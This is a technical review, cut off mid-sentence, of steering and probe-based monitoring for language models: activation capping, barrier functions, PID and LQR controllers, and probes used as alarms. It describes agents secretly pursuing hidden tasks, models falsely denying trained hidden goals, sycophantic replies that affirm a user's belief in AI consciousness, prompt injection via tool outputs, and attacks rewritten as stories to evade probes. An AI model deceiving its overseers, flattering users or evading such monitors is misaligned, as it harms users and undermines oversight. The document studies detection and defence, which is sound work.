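The Assistant Axis is a mean-difference direction on which ordinary Assistant-like answers have high projections. To compute it, researchers prompted Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B to play 275 roles, such as consultant, bard and ghost. For each role they ran 1,200 combinations of a role prompt and a question, and used a judge model to discard answers in which the model didn't play the role. They then took the average hidden state for the model's default behaviour and subtracted the average across the roles it had fully adopted.

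To see when models leave this persona, the researchers had other language models act as users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. Projections stayed in the normal range during help with coding and writing, but fell during therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. Where an answer fell on the axis depended largely on what the user had just said. In a regression, the content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the next answer's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous answer. These results support measuring during the conversation, because a developer can't know in advance when a user will turn from coding to a personal crisis.

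Lu and colleagues' correction is called activation capping, though it sets a minimum:

h′ = h − v·min(v·h − τ, 0)

If the floor τ is 5 and the projection is 7, the minimum is zero and nothing changes. If the projection is 3, the minimum is −2 and the edit adds 2v, which restores the projection to 5. The error signal is how far the projection falls below the floor. The method measures the current hidden state at every token, in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. Because these layers are adjacent, each one receives the state corrected at the previous layer and adds only what is still missing.

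The researchers set the floor at the 25th percentile of the projections from 912,000 sample answers, which included both default behaviour and role-play. They say this is close to the default Assistant's average projection. If so, many ordinary answers, not only extreme ones, must fall somewhat below the floor and receive a small push. A floor calibrated in one language may not suit another.

The side effects were nevertheless small. With the best settings, Qwen and Llama showed no overall loss on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence, and a few scores rose slightly. The researchers chose the settings using the same tests, so the result is somewhat biased in the method's favor.

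The evidence on persona stability comes from replayed conversations. In one, a simulated user became convinced that Qwen was conscious and mentioned that relatives were worried. Without capping, Qwen replied, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind". With capping, its replies to the same messages were more cautious and encouraged healthier behaviour. In another conversation, Qwen told a user who was withdrawing from other people that it would always be there. The capped version still offered support but suggested contact with others. Llama endorsed one user's wish to leave the world behind, while its capped version treated the messages as signs of serious distress.

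The first of these failures is a form of sycophancy, and a refusal would have been a poor remedy for any of them. They best illustrate why a developer might want correction rather than an alarm. But the cases are few and the users invented, and each replay kept the original user's messages, so the user could not react to the improved answers. The reading is also only loosely related to harm. When the researchers assigned a role and later asked a harmful question, position on the axis correlated with the rate of harmful answers at 0.39 to 0.52, depending on the model. The angel and demon roles lay at a similar distance from the Assistant, although the demon gave more harmful answers.

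### Barrier functions

Capping waits until the projection is below the floor and then restores it in one step. It also assumes that a straight boundary separates good hidden states from bad ones. Engineers who keep robots away from obstacles use a more general tool, the control barrier function. This is a function b(h) that is positive in the safe region, zero at its edge and negative outside. The controller limits how fast b may fall, and the limit tightens near the edge:

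rate of change of b ≥ −αb

With α = 0.5, b may fall by up to 2 per time step when it is 4, but by only 0.5 when it is 1. Outside the safe region b is negative, so the same rule requires it to rise.

Tran and colleagues treat the movement of the hidden state from one token to the next as the motion to be controlled. They train a small nonlinear network as b, using answers labelled safe or unsafe. The label covers the whole answer, so the training data count every token of an unsafe answer as unsafe, including harmless opening words. When b is negative at the current token, the controller replaces the model's own movement, h_t − h_{t−1}, with the nearest movement u that satisfies

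∇b(h_t)·u + αb(h_t) ≥ 0

The gradient ∇b is the direction in which b rises fastest. Suppose b fell from 0.3 to −0.5 between two tokens and α is 1. The replacement movement must then raise b by at least 0.5, to a first approximation, and the controller chooses the one closest to the model's original movement. A formula gives this replacement directly, whereas an earlier method, SaP, had to search for its correction by gradient descent at each step and could use only straight boundaries. Tran and colleagues report that their steering is 58 to 79 times faster.

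The method measures the current conversation at each token, and its corrections shape the text that it measures next. It can enforce several constraints together, such as avoiding harm and protecting privacy, by combining their barrier functions into a smooth minimum. In robotics, barrier functions come with a proof that the system stays in the safe region. Tran and colleagues state that for language models, this guarantee holds only if the learned function captures safety, which the proof cannot establish. Their experiments mainly test defences against adversarial prompts, so they offer little evidence on persona stability or truthfulness.

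### What PID adds, and what it measures

All the rules so far use only the current error. Proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, the standard method in industry, also uses the error's history. Its correction is the sum of three terms, which are multiples of the current error (proportional), the accumulated past error (integral) and the error's latest change (derivative).

The integral term removes steady-state error, the gap that a purely proportional controller leaves. Suppose a heater supplies 500 watts for every degree the room is below its 20 °C setpoint, it is 0 °C outside, and the room loses 100 watts for every degree it is warmer than outside. The temperature settles at 16.7 °C, where the heater supplies as much heat as the room loses. It can't reach 20 °C, because the heater would then switch off while the room was still losing 2,000 watts. A stronger heater narrows the gap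 but doesn't close it. An integral term keeps growing as long as any gap remains, until it supplies the 2,000 watts by itself. It tends to make the temperature overshoot, because the accumulated total is still large when the room reaches the setpoint. The derivative term reduces the overshoot by lowering the heater's output as the error shrinks.

Nguyen and colleagues apply this to steering, with layers in the place of time. Their error r(k) is the mean-difference vector at layer k, with prompts of the desired kind as the positives. The steering vector for that layer is

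u(k) = K_p r(k) + K_i Σ_{j<k} r(j) + K_d (r(k) − r(k−1))

where the three constants K set the weight of each term. They show that common steering methods, including Activation Addition and Mean-AcT, amount to the proportional term alone. They also show that the average error follows approximately

e(k+1) = A(e(k) − u(k)) + w

A describes how the layer transforms a small difference, and w is a disturbance that covers whatever this approximation leaves out. Suppose A and w are single numbers, with A = 0.9 and w = 1. Under proportional control with K_p = 0.5, the error settles at 1.8, and even K_p = 1 leaves an error of 1. With an integral term, the error can settle at zero because the accumulated error supplies the required correction of 1.1. In a real model, the integral term cancels only the part of the disturbance that edits to the hidden state can offset.

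To illustrate the theory, Nguyen and colleagues tracked how much of the initial average error remained at each layer of a randomly initialised 150-layer network and of Qwen2.5-3B. The proportional controller left a constant error. Adding the integral term removed this error after a large overshoot, and adding the derivative term reduced the overshoot. A typical model has only a few dozen layers, so the error has little time to settle.

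The main test used prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings that tend to draw toxic continuations. PID-AcT, the PID version of Mean-AcT, reduced the share of toxic continuations from 4.2% to 0.5% on Gemma-2-2B and from 5.8% to 0.7% on Llama-3-8B. The proportional version reduced it to 0.7% on Gemma and 1.2% on Llama. The difference between the two versions is smaller than the paper's reported uncertainties on Gemma and about equal to them on Llama. MMLU scores fell by 1.8 points on Gemma and 0.8 on Llama.

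PID-AcT is still open loop when the model answers a user. It adds αu(k) to the hidden state at layer k, with the same u(k) for everyone. Feedback is used only while Nguyen and colleagues construct the vectors: they steer the undesired prompts at one layer, compute the average error at the next, and use it to set the next vector. A developer can instead apply the vectors by directional ablation, which makes the size of the edit depend on the current hidden state, but the three PID terms still come from the training prompts. Skifstad and colleagues also describe the method as effectively open loop. Its integral term corrects a persistent bias in the average prompt, but not the ways a particular user's conversation differs from that average.

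### The linear quadratic regulator

Skifstad and colleagues set out to supply the missing measurement. They also wanted the controller to act before an error develops, as a driver slows before a bend. They used the linear quadratic regulator (LQR), a classical method that balances the size of the error against the effort of correcting it.

With one number and one layer, an error e and an edit u give a total penalty of q(e − u)² + ru², where q weights the remaining error and r weights the edit. The penalty is smallest when u = qe/(q + r). With q = 3 and r = 1, the controller corrects three quarters of the error and leaves the rest, because a larger edit would add more to the editing penalty than it would remove from the error penalty.

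The full method balances these costs over all layers together. It needs to know what each layer will do to an edit made earlier, so Skifstad and colleagues approximate each layer by its Jacobian, a matrix that describes how a small change in the layer's input changes its output. From the Jacobians they calculate a gain matrix K_k for each layer. The edit is

u_k = (β*_k − v_k·h_k) K_k v_k

The error signal in brackets is the target projection minus the current one. Plain target steering would multiply this error by the direction v_k. The matrix K_k adjusts the size and direction of the correction to account for how later layers will transform it. The target β*_k is a chosen multiple of the distance between the two class averages at that layer, because hidden states have much larger norms at some layers than at others.

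Calculating Jacobians for every new token would be slow, so the researchers calculate them once, around the average hidden states of the desired examples, and reuse the gains. This works only if a layer behaves similarly for different inputs. In Gemma-2-2B, the similarity between Jacobians for unrelated prompts, on a scale from 0 to 1, was about 0.8 in the early and late layers, but in the middle layers it was only about 0.5 even for related prompts. The approximation is therefore weakest in the middle layers, where concepts such as sycophancy are often clearest. The researchers also derive a limit on how far the probe's reading can stray from its target. The limit held in ten trial runs, but one of its constants was estimated from samples, and it applies only to the reading, not to the model's behaviour.

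The controller's gains are fixed, but it recomputes the error at every layer and every new token from the projection of the last token's hidden state. That state reflects the current conversation and the controller's own edits at earlier layers, so the control is closed-loop.

Skifstad and colleagues compared it with other methods on the same toxicity prompts. They included their own PID controller, Setpoint-PID, which uses the measured projection instead of an average over training prompts. Each cell gives the percentage of toxic continuations, with the MMLU score in brackets.

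| Method | Measures the current hidden state? | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | 4.16 (55) | 5.14 (66) | 3.26 (79) |
| Activation Addition | no | 1.10 (36) | 0.56 (48) | 0.16 (61) |
| Mean-AcT | no | 0.50 (55) | 0.72 (66) | 3.64 (78) |
| PID-AcT | no | 0.86 (54) | 0.70 (67) | 3.52 (78) |
| Setpoint-PID | yes | 0.80 (53) | 0.66 (66) | 0.60 (79) |
| LQR | yes | 0.18 (54) | 0.12 (67) | 0.12 (79) |

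LQR reduced toxicity by a factor of 23 to 43 on these models, and by 17 on the larger Qwen-2.5-32B. (The paper's text gives a range of 30 to more than 50, which its table doesn't support.) Activation Addition came close on Qwen-2.5-14B but lowered the MMLU score by 18 points. LQR also raised perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under another language model, so higher values suggest less natural text. On Gemma, perplexity rose from 9.0 to 12.3, the highest of any method tested on that model. The increase was smaller on the other models in the table.

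Comparing the two PID controllers comes closest to isolating the value of live measurement. The version with precomputed vectors and the live version performed almost identically on Gemma and Llama. On Qwen-2.5-14B, where Mean-AcT also failed, the precomputed vectors did not reduce toxicity, while the live version cut it by four fifths. The controllers also define their targets differently, so live measurement may not explain all of that difference.

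The gains in truthfulness were larger, but MMLU scores fell more on some models. Skifstad and colleagues scored models on TruthfulQA by multiplying the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, so that a model could not score well by avoiding every question. LQR raised this score from 46 to 64 on Llama-3-8B without lowering MMLU. It also raised the score from 53 to 76 on Qwen-2.5-14B and from 55 to 85 on Qwen-2.5-32B, but MMLU fell by 7 points on each. ODESteer, another method that reacts to the current hidden state, reached 72 on Qwen-2.5-14B and lost less than one point on MMLU.

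The live PID controller also outscored PID-AcT on Qwen-2.5-14B, 61 to 53. The same comparison on the smaller models is unreliable because the paper reports identical truthfulness results and uncertainties for PID-AcT on Gemma and Llama. At least one of the two rows is probably a copying error.

### Correcting at every token

The LQR controller calculates its gains as if the model were producing a single token, although it takes a new measurement at every token. *COMPASS* (Sahay, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) describes a controller designed around the sequence of tokens and intended to stop a model from contradicting documents that the user has supplied.

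Its sensor isn't a linear probe on hidden states. At each token it measures how much of its attention every attention head places on the documents. A classifier made of many small decision trees converts recent values of these measurements into a risk of hallucination between 0 and 1. The error signal is

e_t = p̂_t − τ

where p̂_t is the risk, smoothed over recent tokens, and τ is the acceptable level. The controller adds a proportional and an integral term, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. (The derivative weight is zero by default, so despite the name PID, this is a two-term controller.) The output increases the attention that selected heads pay to the documents at the next token.

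For example, suppose τ is 0.4 and the smoothed risk stays at 0.6. The error is 0.2, and the proportional term contributes 0.16. The integral term adds 0.04 at each token, so after five tokens it contributes 0.20 and the output would be 0.36. If the risk falls below 0.4, the error becomes negative and the output shrinks.

The controller has several protections that are routine in engineering but missing from most steering methods. It ignores errors smaller than 0.01 so that it doesn't react to noise. It stops accumulating the integral when the output reaches its limit, which prevents a long delay before the output can fall again. It also restricts how much the output can change from one token to the next.

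COMPASS reduced the hallucination rate by 2.8 to 5.8 percentage points on four language models. The reduction is modest, perhaps partly because the actuator is weak. The controller's output can't exceed 1, and 16 heads in each layer share it. If they share it equally, the controller can raise each head's weight on a document token by at most about 6% before the weights are rescaled. The classifiers performed well, with an AUROC between 0.79 and 0.95.

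Of the methods covered so far, COMPASS and the token-by-token controller of Eshraghi and colleagues come closest to a thermostat, because they respond after the model has written something. But both act on the same quantities they measure. Raising attention to the documents directly changes the attention measurements that the classifier uses, just as adding a vector directly changes a probe reading.

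### How much the measurement contributes

The controllers differ in what they compare and in whether their later corrections can respond to earlier ones.

| Method | Error signal | Measures the current conversation? | Responds to its own earlier edits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional steering | whether the prompt passes a similarity threshold | yes, the prompt | no |
| Adaptive strength | 1 minus the probe score | yes | if repeated |
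| Target projection, RAPTOR | target minus reading | yes | if repeated |
| Activation capping | shortfall below a floor | yes, every token | yes |
| Barrier function | violation of a learned limit | yes, every token | yes |
| PID Steering | difference between averages over training prompts | no | only while its vectors are computed |
| LQR | target minus projection | yes, every layer and token | yes |
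| COMPASS | estimated risk minus an acceptable level | yes, every token | yes |

All of these methods except conditional steering and PID Steering can keep measuring and correcting throughout an answer. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, question whether that is necessary. They applied an ordinary steering vector at the last token of the prompt, or at five tokens starting there, and then stopped steering. Across four models and five tasks, which included refusing harmful requests, changing sentiment and formatting answers, these brief edits often kept much of the control gained by steering every token and did less damage to general ability. In two of the tasks, the model first had to work through a mathematics problem, and the edit still affected how it presented the final answer.

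A brief edit can have a lasting effect because each token the model generates becomes part of its input. If the first word of an answer is "Sorry", a refusal will probably follow without further steering. For the same reason, measuring at every token may bring little benefit, since the outcome may already be settled by the time the controller has something to measure.

On OLMo 3 7B, Zhu and Zhu compared the brief edits with two adaptive policies, including Adaptive Activation Steering. The adaptive policies and steering at every token achieved stronger control on several tasks, but none consistently improved on the brief edits in both control and general ability. A developer who cares most about preserving ability could therefore do as well with a fixed edit that stops early as with a more complicated rule that relies on measurement. The strength of the brief edits did have to be tuned for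 each task, which is a form of measurement made in advance.

Measurement should help most where tuning in advance fails, and long conversations are the most likely example. An edit at the start of an answer about Python can't adjust to a disclosure ten turns later, whereas a floor on the Assistant Axis takes effect whenever the projection falls below it. Zhu and Zhu note that longer outputs and tasks needing control at several stages remain to be tested. Lu and colleagues replayed long conversations in two versions, one with capping and one without any steering. A direct test would add a third version, in which the model receives a small fixed push along the Assistant Axis at the start of every answer.

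## The case for using probes only as alarms

When a probe reading sets the strength of an edit, an error in the reading becomes an error in the edit. One way to avoid this is to use the probe only as an alarm. The probe runs on every conversation, and when its reading passes a threshold, the system sends the case to a slower check, such as a large language model that reads the whole text or a person who can look up the user's account. Depending on the result, the system then blocks the answer, rewrites it or leaves it alone.

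Doctors use screening tests as alarms. After a positive result from a cheap test, they order a better one before they operate. A probe is similarly easy to run because the model has already computed the hidden states. But it reduces a conversation to one number, and it can't be used to check facts that the conversation doesn't contain, such as whether a user who wants to break into a server works for the company that owns it.

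Mistakes also do less harm when a probe is used only as an alarm. A false alarm makes the developer run an unnecessary check, which the user usually doesn't notice. If the same reading controlled a steering vector, it would alter the user's answer, and probably no one would find out that the reading was wrong.

Under this view, a developer could still steer or rewrite an answer after the check has confirmed a problem. They should not do so based on the probe reading alone.

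### What a second check costs

Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. A probe catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones. The full check is a language model that catches 90% of the harmful requests it receives and wrongly stops 1% of the harmless ones. The full check costs a tenth of a cent per request, and the probe costs a ten-thousandth of that.

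| Arrangement | Full checks | Cost per day | Harmful requests stopped | Harmless requests stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 0 | $0.10 | 950 | 19,980 |
| Full check on everything | 1,000,000 | $1,000 | 900 | 9,990 |
| Probe, then full check | 20,930 | $21 | 855 | 200 |
| More sensitive probe, then full check | 100,890 | $101 | 891 | 999 |

The two-stage check costs about 2% as much as checking everything. It stops far fewer harmless requests because both stages have to make the same mistake. It also stops fewer harmful ones, since a miss at either stage lets a request through. In the last row, the probe's threshold is lower, so it catches 99% of harmful requests and flags 10% of harmless ones. This recovers most of the lost detections for another $80. A probe acting alone at that threshold would stop 99,900 harmless requests, so a probe used as an alarm can be much more sensitive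 than one that stops requests itself.

The table assumes that the two stages make independent errors, which is optimistic because a harmless request full of hacking vocabulary may mislead both. If the full check wrongly stopped 10% of the harmless requests that the probe flagged, the third row would show 1,998 instead of 200, which is still a tenth of what the probe alone would stop.

The checks also show the developer how many alarms are false, but not what the probe missed. In the third row, 50 of the 979,070 unflagged requests are harmful, so the developer would have to check almost 20,000 unflagged requests at random to expect to find one harmful request.

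The assumed accuracy may also be too high, especially for agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, notes that a 5% false-positive rate per reading gives a 40% chance of at least one false alarm over ten independent readings. In one of Gao's tests, a probe predicted whether an agent would obey a malicious instruction planted in a tool's output with an AUROC of 0.92. But at a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5% of cases, it caught none of the 38 cases with an unsafe run. Gao calls the test inconclusive because the plan required at least 40 such cases. On two other datasets, monitors that combined hidden states with the visible text caught 64% and 72% at the corresponding setting.

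### Short passages in long prompts

A second check can't catch harmful cases that fail to trigger the alarm. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes such a failure in probes that a Google DeepMind team trained to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The roughly 3,200 training examples included no long prompts. To test the probes on long prompts, the team buried harmful requests in enough computer code to approach the model's limit of about a million tokens. A linear probe with mean pooling missed 14% of attacks in short prompts and 99% in long ones. An attention-pooled probe missed 10% and 88%.

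Attention pooling fails on million-token prompts because the tiny weights on harmless tokens add up. Suppose a harmful request has 20 tokens, each with an attention score q·h of 7, and all other tokens score 0. The harmful tokens receive 96% of the total weight in a 1,000-token prompt but 2% in a million-token prompt.

The team's new designs keep the strongest local evidence instead of averaging over the whole prompt. MultiMax scores every token in several ways, keeps the highest score of each kind and adds them up. Another design takes an attention-weighted average over each window of ten tokens and keeps the highest average, so one misleading token has less influence than in MultiMax unless it gets most of the weight in its window. Like the team's attention probe, both designs first pass each hidden state through a small network, so they aren't strictly linear probes.

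The team also searched for designs automatically with AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and builds on the ones that score best. It tried about 2,500 designs and arrived at one similar to MultiMax.

| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean pooling | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.2% |
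| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| MultiMax | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% | 5.4% |
| Best window of ten tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| AlphaEvolve's final design | 9.7% | 4.8% | 1.7% | 2.5% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.0% |

The weighted error covers nine kinds of test prompt and counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. Training an attention probe on long prompts also solved the problem, but it took 22 times the resources of training on short ones. These results may understate how well a linear probe can perform. On a separate set of public datasets, the team's linear probes had a median AUROC of 0.81, against 0.94 for ordinary logistic regression. The team attributes the gap to training settings chosen for larger probes.

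The paper says that one of the new probes outperforms every language model tested as a classifier, but its results show lower errors for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro. The safer conclusion is that the probes came close, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

Combining a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash worked better than using either alone, though the margins of error are wide. The combined system passes prompts with probe scores below a lower threshold, flags those above an upper threshold and sends the rest to Flash. At its most accurate setting, it sent 8% of prompts to Flash according to the paper's main text, but about 3% according to an appendix. Some settings outperformed Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost.

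The probe alone decides what happens to the highest- and lowest-scoring inputs, so it is not quite being used only as an alarm. A developer could easily send the highest-scoring inputs to Flash as well. The low-scoring ones are harder to deal with. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote attacks as stories, the window-based probe missed 42% of them at its usual threshold, twice the rate for Flash. The team says its methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

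### When the probe knows more than the text

The case for using probes only as alarms depends on the second check having better information than the probe. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) compared probes with language models that read the text, and found cases where the models did not have better information.

They collected 163,016 conversations, half of which contain a statement that the AI has reason to believe is false, and trained probes on up to 152,980 of them. In many of these conversations, the AI answers a question truthfully or falsely and then has to say whether its answer was accurate. The probes read nine open models from the Qwen3.5, Nemotron-3 and Kimi families. The simplest probe averages linear probes from six layers, and the most complex is a small transformer that reads many layers and tokens together.

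In the main tests, the researchers gave agents an ordinary task and, in some runs, told them to carry out a hidden second task. After each step, the researchers added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "No" and "Yes". This method suits an alarm better than a controller because the question can go on a separate branch of the conversation, which the agent never continues.

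The best probe had an AUROC of 0.987 on the SHADE-Arena tasks and 0.980 on the BashArena tasks, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the strongest text monitor. The gap was larger at a false-positive rate of 1%. On the largest Qwen model, the best probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after the hidden task began than Kimi K3 did as a text monitor. However, the researchers set these thresholds on the test data. The text monitors also saw only the agents' actions, and would have been stronger if they had seen the agents' private reasoning too.

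The probes improved with more training data and showed no sign of levelling off at the full training set. They were much weaker on the smallest model of each family. Rewording the added question changed a probe's AUROC by up to 0.33 on Qwen3.5-2B, but by at most 0.06 on Qwen models with 9 billion parameters or more. On most of the larger models, the linear probes scored within 0.05 of the complex ones. Kimi K3 was the exception, with 0.89 for the linear probes and 0.98 for the two most complex kinds.

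The alarm-only view is harder to defend when the text doesn't show whether a model is being honest. In one experiment, two versions of a model both denied having a particular hidden goal, though one had been trained to have it. With the private reasoning removed, the conversations looked alike, so a text monitor could not tell them apart. A probe separated the true denials from the false ones with an AUROC of about 0.995. Across eight models with different hidden goals, the AUROC exceeded 0.90 for five and was 0.63 for the worst.

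Sycophancy can pose the same problem. In another test, the researchers kept exam questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten, then added a hint that led it to a different answer. Someone who reads only the final answer can't tell whether it reflects the model's belief. On the Qwen models with at least 9 billion parameters, the most complex probe made this distinction almost perfectly. So did a simpler method, which measured how likely the model was to say, when asked, that it would have answered differently without help.

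A second check for sycophancy should therefore involve more than reading the answer. It could involve questioning the model, or asking it the original question again without the user's opinion and comparing the answers. That would take about as much compute as one more answer, which is practical if the probe flags few cases. Hollinsworth and colleagues recommend probes for monitoring any potentially risky model, but they warn that false positives may be a problem in realistic use.

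### Same topic, different purpose

False positives do the most damage when they affect people with a legitimate reason to discuss a dangerous topic. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) tests this case with pairs of requests that share a topic and have a similar form, where one asks for harmful help and the other for help with legitimate work. For instance, a request to adapt malware for an attack and a request to analyse malware after an attack use much of the same vocabulary.

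Schwarz trained mean-difference probes on 100 plainly harmful and 100 ordinary requests and set the thresholds to catch about 95% of the harmful requests. He then applied the unchanged probes to 70 matched pairs.

| Model | AUROC, broad test | AUROC, matched pairs | Harmful requests caught (of 70) | Harmless requests blocked (of 70) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 0.701 | 70 | 69 |
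| Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 69 | 69 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.999 | 0.812 | 66 | 57 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 70 | 68 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 66 | 48 |

Yet the same probes blocked at most 3 of 250 harmless requests in XSTest, a standard test for over-refusal. They also ranked the harmful request above its harmless match in 58 to 65 of the 70 pairs, but no single threshold worked for every pair. For example, if the harmful and harmless requests score 5 and 4 in one pair and 3 and 2 in another, a threshold low enough to catch the harmful request scoring 3 also blocks the harmless one scoring 4.

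Other kinds of probe, fitted to the same small training set, made the opposite mistake. They blocked at most 15 of the 70 harmless requests but caught only 14 to 47 of the harmful ones.

Better training helped considerably. On three of the models, probes trained on matched pairs reached an AUROC of 0.98 or higher on pairs held out from training, so the hidden states contain much of the distinction. Covariance-corrected probes and a related method, fitted to about 3,000 more varied requests, caught 61 to 68 of the harmful requests and blocked 9 to 18 of the harmless ones. The worst figures therefore reflect limited training as much as any general limit of probes. They also don't predict error rates in real traffic, since language models drafted the pairs and no human independently reviewed the labels.

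However, better training can't supply facts that are missing from the prompt. Whether someone may test a server for weaknesses depends on who owns it, and an attacker can claim permission as easily as an employee can. Schwarz concludes that a high score alone should not override trusted information about the user, and that a low score should not switch off other safeguards. He didn't test a complete system with a second check. Such a check would need records of who the user is, because a language model that reads only the request has no more information about permission than the probe has.

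These results also show when a two-stage check saves little work. If a company's customers are mostly security professionals, a probe like the ones in the table would flag most of their harmless requests, and the company would run almost as many full checks as it would without a probe. That would still be better than having the probe trigger a refusal vector, which would push the model to refuse most of those customers.

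### Probes in deployed systems

AI companies already use probes as a first stage. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's defence against jailbreaks that work on many different questions. Lightweight classifiers screen all traffic and pass suspicious exchanges to classifiers that use more compute and judge each response in the context of the conversation. The system also combines linear probes with separate classifiers, so a probe is only one input to the verdict.

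The defence uses a fortieth of the compute needed to apply the baseline classifier to every exchange. It refuses 0.05% of production traffic, but this figure includes justified refusals, so it isn't a false-positive rate. In more than 1,700 hours of attempts to break the system, no attack obtained answers to all eight target questions that were as detailed as an undefended model's.

Claude Opus 5 reportedly has a similar arrangement for cybersecurity. According to NeuralTrust, which sells related security products, a probe screens all traffic and sends flagged conversations to a language model trained as a classifier. Anthropic also lifts some blocks for security professionals who apply and pass its vetting. The vetting provides the kind of information that Schwarz found missing from a probe score.

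These systems look for dangerous requests, which are acceptable to block. They are weaker evidence about sycophancy or an unstable persona, because in those cases the developer usually wants a better answer rather than none.

### Delay

Supporters of feedback control object that an alarm comes too late. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes evaluate an agent's step after it has been taken, so if the step deletes a file, the alarm sounds after the file is gone. Running probes earlier helps with some harms. The Gemini probes run on the prompt before the model answers, and Gao's probe runs on the hidden states before the agent's next action. But a prompt doesn't always show what the answer will contain, and flattery may appear only in the answer's third paragraph.

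To prevent harm, the developer has to hold the answer back until the check is finished. Suppose the check takes two seconds and the probe flags 2.1% of requests, as in the earlier example. The average delay is only 0.04 seconds, but people who often discuss sensitive topics may wait two seconds for almost every reply. If the model keeps writing during the check at 50 tokens a second, the user receives 100 tokens of the answer before the check finishes. A full check is also too slow to approve every correction in token-by-token steering, because at two seconds per token, a 500-token answer would take nearly 17 minutes.

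An alarm also does nothing below its threshold. If a model drifts slightly further from its usual persona in each of ten replies, perhaps none of the replies is bad enough to flag. Activation capping would start correcting the drift as soon as the projection fell below its floor.

In a conversation, though, a two-second check can run while the user reads and types. If it detects sycophancy in the last answer, the developer can correct the next one without making the user wait. The check can also look at the last ten replies together, which makes a slow drift easier to see. The speed of feedback steering is therefore a clear advantage only when the harm happens within a single answer or when an agent acts without waiting for a person.

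## How probe errors reach the controlled behaviour

A feedback controller's speed is useful only if its corrections are right. The controller stops correcting once the probe reading reaches the setpoint, but whether the behaviour has reached the intended level by then depends on how the behaviour and the edit each affect the reading. A one-variable model with invented numbers can show what may happen, though real language models are much more complicated.

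### Four loops with the same reading

Let z be how sycophantic an answer really is, on a scale from 0 to 1 that a perfect judge would use. Without steering the level is z₀, and an edit of strength u changes it in proportion:

z = z₀ + gu

The probe returns

y = az + cu + b + n

The slope a is how much the reading rises for each unit increase in the behaviour. Each unit of edit also changes the reading directly, by c. The bias b is a constant error, and the noise n is a random error that varies from token to token. If the edit is αv and the probe reads the edited hidden state, c is w·v, so a developer can calculate it exactly. To find g, the developer has to examine what the model writes.

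A controller with integral action keeps changing u until the average reading equals the setpoint r. Setting y = r and ignoring noise gives

u = (r − b − az₀)/(ag + c)

Suppose that z₀ = 0.8, r = 0.2 and a = 1.

| Loop | g | c | b | Edit u | Reading y | True level z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate probe | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Biased probe | 1 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Weak edit | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 | −1.0 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
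| Backfiring edit | −0.1 | 0.6 | 0 | −1.2 | 0.2 | 0.92 |

The biased probe reads 0.1 too low, so the controller stops while the answer is still at 0.3. A high AUROC does not rule out this error, because adding the same constant to every score leaves their order, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged. A wrong slope causes a similar error. With a slope of a = 0.5 and no bias or direct effect, z settles at 0.4.

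If the developer knew the bias, they could lower the setpoint to 0.1 and get the behaviour they wanted, so a constant bias is harmless once measured. But no single setpoint can offset a bias that differs between conversations.

The controller can also make acceptable answers worse. If an answer's true level starts at 0.2, the biased probe reads 0.1, and the controller makes the answer more sycophantic until the probe reads 0.2 and the true level is 0.3. A one-sided rule, like activation capping, would not change this answer, but it would still push answers unnecessarily if the probe read too high.

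With the weak edit, the reading falls by 0.6, but 0.5 of that is the direct effect. The share of the change that comes from behaviour is

ag/(ag + c)

which is one sixth here. For the backfiring edit the share is negative, −0.2. Each time the reading falls by 0.1, the answer becomes 0.02 more sycophantic, and the controller keeps going because the reading is improving.

The reading is 0.2 in every row, so a developer who looks only at readings can't tell these loops apart. RAPTOR reached its target region every time, but that could happen with any of these loops. Skifstad and colleagues measured behaviour separately from the readings. They had models continue "Once upon a time" 500 times at each of several setpoints, and a judge model counted the continuations that contained the intended concept. Changing the setpoint changed how often the concept appeared, but the relationship differed between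 concepts, so a setpoint that works for one concept may not work for another.

Putting the probe below the lowest edited layer removes the direct effect. Information in a transformer passes upwards through the layers, so an edit at layer 20 can affect later hidden states at layer 15 only through the words the model writes. But lower layers may represent the concept poorly. In Qwen3-30B, for instance, the early layers barely distinguished sycophantic from justified agreement.

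Moving the probe doesn't make the edit more effective. With g = 0.1 and c = 0, the controller would need an edit of −6 instead of −1 to reach its target. The controller would now correct the behaviour, but the edit would be large enough to risk damaging the text.

### More gain, more sensor error

A proportional controller makes a partial correction, u = K(r − y). It leaves some of the original error in place but also passes on less of the probe's error. With a = 1 and c = 0, let L = Kg, which engineers call the loop gain. The behaviour settles at

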